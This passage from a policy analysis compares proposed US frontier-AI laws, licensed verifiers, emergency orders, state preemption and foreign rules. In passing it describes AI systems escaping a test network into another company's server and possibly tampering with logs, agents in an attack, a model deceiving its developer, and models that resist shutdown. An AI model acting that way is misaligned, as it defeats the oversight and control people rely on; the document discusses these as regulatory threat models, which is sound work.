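The bill's incident reporting goes further than the states' laws. California, New York and Illinois count the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The House text drops that condition. If a model escaped from a test network and entered another company's server without hurting anyone, as in the earlier example, the developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that it had lost control, whether or not the model had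 tampered with its logs. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company might argue that it never lost control of an agent it could have switched off at any time.

### Licensed verifiers

The annual audit checks compliance, while the IVO that each very large developer must hire would assess adequacy, including for models that the company uses only internally. An applicant for an IVO license must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it will keep its methods up to date, and how it will check that developers fix the problems it finds. An IVO may subcontract specialized work, such as biological testing, but remains responsible for the result.

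The IVO must report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether it thinks the plan is enough. If the IVO later learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has gained a new ability, it must issue a supplemental report within a week.

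The developer chooses its IVO, and the bill doesn't require the central payment or random assignment that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful. It leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which would work somewhat like the back-checks in Gujarat.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if, for example, it departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or uses obsolete methods. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule gives an IVO a good reason to report problems. The threat of a lawsuit would give it little reason to do so, because the bill makes IVOs immune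 from claims over catastrophes except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection of this kind, few firms might be willing to assess models that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

The bill is weakest on what happens after a bad report. It penalizes very large developers for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a report or misleading officials, but not clearly for having inadequate safeguards or rejecting the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap, but the phrase could also mean corrections by the IVOs themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill lets developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat.

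The system would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the first IVO with room for a client got its license in mid-2028, the largest developers would have until mid-2029 to hire one, and the first report could come as late as the end of 2029. Commenting on another proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the necessary evaluation methods and certified assessors do not yet exist and will take several years to create. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act might reply that a market for assessors won't develop until the law creates demand for them. One supporter, Nat Purser of the auditing organization AVERI, praises the bill's auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases but still wants changes to the text.

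### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

IVOs would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this standard if its model's anticipated benefits outweigh the model's catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. If the chance of the catastrophe over the model's lifetime is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. The dividing line is 2 percent, which is $20 billion divided by $1 trillion.

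Nobody can currently measure this probability well enough to tell 1 percent from 3 percent. If companies released 50 comparable models, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 61 percent if each model carried a 1 percent risk, and 22 percent if each carried a 3 percent risk. A record of 50 releases without a catastrophe would therefore be some evidence for the lower figure, but would not come close to ruling out the higher one. But there aren't 50 comparable models, because new models keep gaining abilities that the old ones lacked. Two honest IVOs could arrive at 1 percent and 3 percent, and the developer would be free to hire the one with the lower estimate.

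The benefits are uncertain too, and much of the information about them will come from the developer, which wants to release the model. If the developer persuades its IVO that the benefits will be $40 billion instead of $20 billion, a 3 percent risk is acceptable. The bill also doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those an older model doesn't already provide. If an older model already provides $15 billion of the $20 billion, the new one adds only $5 billion, and even a 1 percent risk is too high.

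| Chance of a $1 trillion loss | Expected loss | $5 billion in benefits | $20 billion in benefits | $40 billion in benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1% | $10 billion | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3% | $30 billion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 5% | $50 billion | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The test also leaves out many ordinary harms, because it weighs all of a model's anticipated benefits against only its catastrophic risks. In the earlier example of novices who attack computer networks, none of the $1.2 billion a year in added damage would count against the model unless a single attack could pass the $1 billion threshold.

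A very useful model could pass despite a high level of risk. With $100 billion in benefits, even a 9 percent chance of losing $1 trillion would be acceptable. Once a model passes, the definition doesn't require any more safeguards, however cheap they are. Suppose a $100 million filter would cut the risk of that loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, preventing an expected $5 billion in losses. A model with $20 billion in benefits would pass without the filter, so the developer could leave it out. Requiring every safeguard worth more than its cost would solve this problem, though assessors would still have to estimate the same probabilities.

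One argument for the test is that any decision to release a risky model involves this kind of comparison, which developers now make alone. The bill would make the developer submit its reasoning to an outsider, who would have to write an assessment. A fixed limit on risk would be simpler, but it would treat a model that speeds up medical research the same as one that writes advertisements.

### How an emergency order would work

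The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the model's development, its release or its use inside the company, and could apply to frontier developers of any size. Instead of shutting a model down completely, the Secretary could, for example, block a single group of users or allow the model to run only with certain safeguards.

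An IVO that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary has no deadline to respond and can decide to do nothing. Reports to Congress would list the orders the Secretary issued but not the warnings the Secretary rejected. State attorneys general who sign up would also receive the IVO's referrals, so a warning could reach officials outside the department.

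If the Secretary acts, there are two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there isn't time. A final order requires a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2028:

| Date | What happens |
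|---|---|
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 10 April | Deadline for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on the last day |
| 15 April | The provisional order expires after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 14 July | A final order issued on 15 April expires after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding based on current facts. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary or an appointee of the Secretary also decides the case. Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except to hear constitutional claims. A company could therefore have to keep a model switched off for 45 days before a judge looks at the evidence. After that,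 it can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who does so willfully could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill is less clear about when a risk is imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material possibility of harm. On a broad reading, the Secretary could act against a model that already has dangerous abilities, even if nobody is about to misuse it. A narrower reading would require the harm itself to be close. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not cause $1 billion in damage, so an order during the attack would have depended on what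 the agents might do next.

The FRONTIER Act would also make an emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would not apply to restrictions made on other grounds. If the Act had been in force when the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model, the government would have needed an emergency order if it had given imminent catastrophic risk as its reason.

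### Trahan's revision

In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand safety incident reporting and require disclosures and audits where companies use AI to build new models largely without people (recursive self-improvement).

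None of these three changes appears to have a published text, so it is unclear how they would work. The requirements on recursive self-improvement are probably the hardest to write, because developers already use AI for much of their programming. The bill would have to specify how much human involvement is too little and who measures it. It is also unknown whether Trahan would keep the test that weighs benefits against risk, or change who may issue an emergency order.

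### Other proposals for stopping a model

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed requiring permission before the release of the most advanced AI models. Their bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review those models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. It lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. More recent proposals differ mainly in who would assess a model and who could stop it.

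| Proposal | Scope | Assessor | Power to stop a model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Licensed IVOs, for very large developers | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | Up to $10 million a day for violating an order, and possible prison |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Approval before release | At least $1 million a day |
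| American AI Security Act | Frontier models before release | National Security Agency | Review before release | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Not reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and advanced AI development | A new federal agency | A ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause on advanced development until the agency exists | Not reported |

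The bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make the Energy Department responsible for testing. The department oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience with secret and dangerous technology. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, civil-liberties advocates and industry will probably question why an energy agency, instead of an independent commission, should approve AI models. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system based on its test results. Congress could then design that system with evidence it doesn't have now.

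Anthropic shared its draft bill privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft builds on the company's June framework, which covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The framework would therefore include a laboratory that spends heavily but has no sales, which the FRONTIER Act exempts from audits. But the draft makes it harder to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could suspend one, and it would have to convince a federal judge that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control poses a near-term risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act.

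Requiring the government to go to a judge first protects a company from an official with weak evidence or a political motive. It also takes time, and the judge would have to evaluate technical evidence that even experts find hard to interpret. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act at once, but a company could be subject to a mistaken order until a court corrects it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed stronger measures. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), his outline of 30 November includes risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests. He also suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still opposes a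 complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, replied that slowing down is not enough and that the law must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

The scope of Casar's bill would depend heavily on how it defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring lists several of the bill's criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep operating when someone tries to shut the system down. Existing models arguably meet the first two. The ban might not yet apply to anything if a model had to meet every criterion, but it could apply to products already on sale if meeting one were enough.

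Two other proposals would make it easier to turn a model off. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. The bill would also create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards.

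### Permission before release

The FRONTIER Act lets a company release a model unless the government intervenes. The June draft took the same approach. It relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Under a permission system, the company would have to wait for the government to agree.

Supporters of requiring permission argue that some releases are irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights and the Secretary then issues an emergency order, the order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them. It probably wouldn't bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights, and it wouldn't erase that person's copy.

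Requiring permission to release a model also shifts the burden of proof from the government to the company. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. When evidence is this unclear, a model might be released if the government must prove it dangerous but held back if the company must prove it safe. The requirement would also apply equally to every developer, so a careful company would not lose customers to a rival that skipped the review.

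Opponents point to the cost of delay. If the $20 billion in benefits from the earlier example arrived evenly over a year, a three-month review would delay or lose about $5 billion of them. The review would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion loss by more than half a percentage point, for example from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. A review that found nothing wrong with most models, or missed the dangerous ones, would cost more than it saved. Nobody knows these probabilities, and the FRONTIER Act's own test has the same problem.

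The government would also need many more specialists. According to IAPP, the June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, about ten times its present budget, but the FRONTIER Act provides no appropriation, only fees to cover the cost of registration. An understaffed reviewer would have to approve models without proper testing or make companies wait, which would be hardest on small companies.

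Another objection to licensing is that an official who can refuse permission can use that power to punish a company for its politics or favor a friendly one. Emergency orders could be abused in the same way, but they require a specific finding and expire after a fixed time. A slow or biased licensing office could keep a model off the market by not making a decision.

Reviewing a model just before release may be too late, since the breaches of 2026 happened during training or testing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers development and internal use, but somebody would have to notice the danger and tell the Secretary in time. Amodei's proposed assessments before training and internal use would come earlier, but companies would need them far more often than reviews before release.

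### What could pass

In September, Obernolte hoped that the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and that the House could vote in December on a bill that combined it with other parts of the June package. There is no sign that the hearing or the vote had taken place by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. During the closing session, Congress has paid more attention to limits on AI chip exports, which members want to add to the annual defense bill. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

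Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Under the Senate's current rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If everyone votes, overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks Congress does not yet have the votes to override a veto.

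A bill that Trump might sign is therefore more likely to become law than one that would need Congress to override his veto. His June executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, and he has promised never to stifle AI, so he would probably reject a bill that required permission before release or banned superintelligence. He might accept weaker requirements, such as mandatory incident reporting, which his Super Intelligence Force is considering, or outside audits, which the companies that signed the White House Accord have already agreed to. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and third-party audits. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, but Trahan could lose Republican support if she goes ahead without Obernolte.

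Democrats also have to agree among themselves. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they want to keep control of the issue. Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members from both parties. It can help write bills, but the committees decide which ones move forward.

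## Should federal law replace state law?

Any federal law on frontier models would also have to settle what happens to the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress could leave them in place, set a national minimum that states may exceed, or stop states from acting at all. The Trump administration has tried for a year to hold back state AI laws without waiting for Congress, so far with more political than legal success.

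### How preemption works

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can write preemption into a statute (express preemption), for example by barring states from requiring audits of AI developers. Courts then decide which state laws the ban covers.

Even if a federal statute doesn't mention state law, a court can find that it overrides a state law when a company can't obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Suppose federal law required developers to report an incident within 72 hours and a state required a report within 24. A developer could satisfy both by reporting within 24 hours, so the state's deadline would probably stand. If federal law instead forbade developers to tell anyone but federal officials for a month, they couldn't obey both, and federal law would override the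 state's deadline. Courts also occasionally find that Congress has regulated a subject so completely that states can't regulate it at all.

The federal minimum wage is a floor because states can set a higher wage but not a lower one. A federal ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules, even if Congress's rule is weak.

An executive order can't displace state law by itself. It directs federal agencies, and it binds anyone else only when the President uses a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush did not override Texas's limits on repeated challenges to a conviction. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress gave it that authority.

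Courts can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution directly, for example by restricting free speech or placing excessive burdens on trade between states. Opponents of a state AI law can therefore sue even without a federal AI statute. But it is currently hard to argue that the state frontier laws conflict with federal law, because federal law places no comparable duties on frontier developers.

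### Attempts without a statute

Supporters of preemption first sought it through Congress. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then used his existing powers to sign Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband program's money that is for purposes other than building networks. Neither measure cancels a state law, because the task force has to persuade a judge and a state can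 keep its law if it gives up the money.

The order also told the White House science office to recommend legislation that would preempt state laws in conflict with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). This suggests that an order alone is not enough to preempt those laws.

A letter had more effect in Utah. HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used the same thresholds as California's SB 53, which are 10^26 operations and, for the heaviest duties, $500 million in revenue. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. The bill would also have required child protection plans for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. A House committee approved it without dissent.

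On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill then died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to reintroduce it next session. The letter had no legal force, so Utah's legislators could have passed the bill anyway. The dispute did not stop Fiefia from winning a June primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote.

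In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes the White House framework as covering seven priorities on which Congress should act or refrain from acting. The framework does not affect state law unless Congress adopts it.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and courts are free to disagree. The Colorado example was also out of date, because the state's governor had signed a replacement for the act seven weeks earlier.

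Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over that act. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April, but Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled on the suits. The suits may have added to the pressure for repeal, but they did not settle whether federal law preempts any part of the act. In late November it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

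### The three-year freeze

The House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act began with a broader clause in their June discussion draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model of any size. Development covered everything before release, including the decision on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. States could still have regulated a model after its release and applied their general laws.

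The ban would have ended three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The draft's system of outside verification would have expired on the same day, so if Congress had done nothing, states would have regained their powers just as the largest developers stopped facing federal audits.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the ban could reach all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office agreed, but said the draft would "federalize" them. The office also listed a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

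On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state measures in court. The draft expressly protected laws on the use of AI, so its supporters could answer the objection there, but their answer was weaker for laws on frontier models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its preemption clause made it harmful on balance as written.

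### What section 9(b) would close to the states

The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban and made it permanent. Under section 9(b) of the House of Representatives text, states could not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- **Transparency:** disclosing how a developer manages catastrophic risk, what its tests found, and related facts about its models.
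- **Outside checks:** audits, evaluations or certification of a developer's work on catastrophic risk, including any duty to give auditors access.
- **Incident reporting:** telling state officials about safety or security incidents, or other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

The bill would take away much of states' power to write rules for frontier developers, but its savings clauses keep four kinds of state law: general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules for a state government's own AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could probably continue, because it appears to rest on general laws. State attorneys general who sign up could also sue developers for breaking many of the federal rules.

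The word "new" could cause years of litigation. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a July summary that the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a court would give far more weight to the statute's wording. A state could argue that "new" means obligations created after the federal act, which would leave all three laws in force. Developers would answer that the bill stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties.

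On the broader reading, some developers would have fewer duties than they have now. One example is a frontier developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI development over the past three years. California requires it to publish and follow a framework, and Illinois will require an annual audit. Federal law would require neither, because the developer's spending is below the $1 billion minimum to count as large under the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would still stop the states from requiring them, because it protects developers of any size.

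Another gap could open because Section 9 has no start date of its own. It would normally apply from enactment, but large developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, California could lose its power to enforce SB 53's framework rules that day, and the federal duty to have a framework might not apply until 1 July 2028. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but for up to a year no law written for frontier developers would require them to follow one.

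California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. So might a state law requiring developers to secure their test environments or be able to shut a model down, since neither is a duty to disclose, undergo an outside check or report. Developers could argue that Congress meant to keep states out of model development altogether, because one of the savings clauses protects rules on the use of AI only if they place no obligations on developers concerning training, evaluation or release. The state would reply that the ban itself covers only three subjects. If that argument won, states could still require developers to prevent a model from escaping, though not to report an escape.

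### One state, two audits a year

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that replaces this ban with a federal minimum standard. According to Broadband Breakfast, state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. The full text is not yet public.

For example, federal law might require one compliance audit a year, as the FRONTIER Act does for large developers, while a state requires two.

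| Federal rule on preemption | What happens to the state's second audit |
|---|---|
| No clause on state law | It probably stands, because a developer can obey both laws |
| June draft | It falls for three years if it covers work before a model's release |
| Section 9(b) | It falls, unless the state law is older and a court reads "new" as protecting it |
| November floor | It stands, because two audits protect the public more than one |

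The June draft provided for federal reviews twice a year, so the state would have required reviews no more often than Congress. The draft would still have overridden the state's law, because it displaced state rules on development whether or not they were stricter.

A federal floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and weaker in another. Suppose a state requires two audits a year but lets the auditor own shares in the developer, which the FRONTIER Act forbids. If a court compares the laws provision by provision, the developer needs two audits a year by independent auditors, a combination that neither legislature chose. If the court compares them as a whole, it has to decide whether more frequent audits matter more than independent auditors. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by specifying how to compare the laws and who decides. Until it does, a developer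 might have to comply with both laws while waiting for a court to rule.

### The case for one rulebook

Industry's main argument is that complying with many different laws costs money without making anyone safer. If ten states each required two audits a year and none accepted another's, a developer would need 20. A moderately thorough audit costs roughly $1 million, so the developer would spend $20 million a year, or 4 percent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. Repeating the work would also take up the time of a few hundred specialists. States could avoid most of this by accepting one another's audits, but nothing requires them to.

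The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates much larger benefits. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If preemption sped up adoption only a quarter as much, the extra revenue fell in proportion, and the other $39 billion stayed the same, the total would be about $180 billion. A full comparison would also subtract any harm that the displaced laws would have prevented.

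The estimate also has little bearing on section 9(b). It covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, while the bill mainly targets a few laws on catastrophic risk. One of the best examples given by CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, is also mostly outside the bill's reach. He told a Washington panel that some states require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. This is a real problem for companies, but the savings clause for minors would leave much of it in place. The three frontier laws, by contrast, share most of their wording.

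Industry's stronger argument is that states may keep adding requirements. Illinois has already added an audit requirement, and California's governor has proposed baseline safety standards and emergency shutdown powers. Lobbying state by state has not reliably stopped such laws. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May, but he signed it.

### The case for leaving room for the states

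States can answer that Congress has not enacted rules to replace theirs. California's law had been in force for five months when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors released their June draft, and Illinois is due to require audits from 2028 even if Congress does nothing. If the Illinois audits turn out to be expensive and uninformative, other states and Congress can learn from that. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy", though three legislatures that copy one another's wording are not testing very different approaches.

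The technology also changes quickly. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of a temporary freeze, and section 9(b) has no end date. If a new catastrophic risk appeared after enactment, a state could not require developers to disclose how they manage it, and Congress might take years to respond. But a frontier model can harm people in every state, and a state with weak rules exposes its neighbors. Fiefia told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9(b) divides authority in a fairly similar way, but it would bar the core of his own bill.

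Keith reports that EPIC's president, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest protections that states have enacted and leave direct contradictions between state and federal law to the ordinary rules on conflict. If Congress matched the strongest state on every point, a ceiling and a floor would have the same effect on the day the law passed. Companies would have one standard, and nobody would lose an existing protection. The two sides would then disagree only about whether a state may later go further before Congress is ready to.

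## What do allied countries require, and how do they work with the United States?

American developers that sell abroad must also follow foreign rules. The European Union's rules are the strictest among US allies. They already require developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, which no US federal law does. South Korea has a lighter version of the same duty. Japan and Britain rely mostly on cooperation.

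### Europe's rules for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against digital and physical attack.

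The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of risks than American law. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

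The AI Act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how to meet them. CSET explains that regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Other companies have to prove compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

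Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory to the EU's code of practice must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's systemic risks and its mitigations, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, but since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists model recalls as a possible enforcement action. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

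The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the requests changed anything.

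### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to respond to incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The act also regulates high-impact uses such as hiring and lending, which American lawmakers mostly handle separately. But its largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

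Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then issue guidance. A company that ignored the guidance would mostly risk its reputation and its relations with officials.

Britain has no law on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them by agreement with developers and publishes many of its results, but it cannot block a release.

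| Place | Duty to assess and mitigate frontier risks | Who receives the results | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, above 10^25 operations | AI Office | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| South Korea | Yes, from 10^26 operations | Science ministry | 30 million won |
| Japan | No specific duty | Government, if it investigates | None |
| Britain | No specific duty | AISI, if the developer agrees | None |

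### One document for two laws

A developer can use much of the same paperwork in California and Europe. SB 53 and the Code both require a framework covering risk thresholds, mitigations, security and internal responsibility. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both. METR (2025) outlined a developer framework that marks which sections come from the Code or the AI Act.

Where one law is stricter, the developer can write its framework to that standard. For example, the Code requires a developer to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must describe who holds each responsibility. A framework that did so would probably also meet California's looser requirement to describe internal governance.

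The release reports can overlap too. California accepts a system card, so the developer could publish one and send the European AI Office the same text with a confidential annex. The annex would contain details that could help an attacker or a competitor if made public.

This approach is limited partly because the rules cover different models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above Europe's threshold but below California's. The outside checks also differ. The Code calls for independent evaluators to test the model in many cases, while Illinois's audit will check whether a developer followed its framework, so even an excellent European evaluation could not replace the Illinois audit.

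Incident reports are the hardest to combine. California's report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a much more detailed European report, covering the chain of events, the parties affected, corrective actions and the root cause. The first European report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the problem is resolved.

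A company could reuse a detailed European report in California, but the two jurisdictions often require reports on different events. Suppose a released model permanently disables part of a power grid's control system, causing $2 million in damage and no injuries. Europe would require a report within two days, while California would probably require none. If an unreleased model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk but caused no harm, California would require a report within 15 days. Europe's definition of a serious incident depends on actual harm, so the developer might not have to report the deception to the AI Office.

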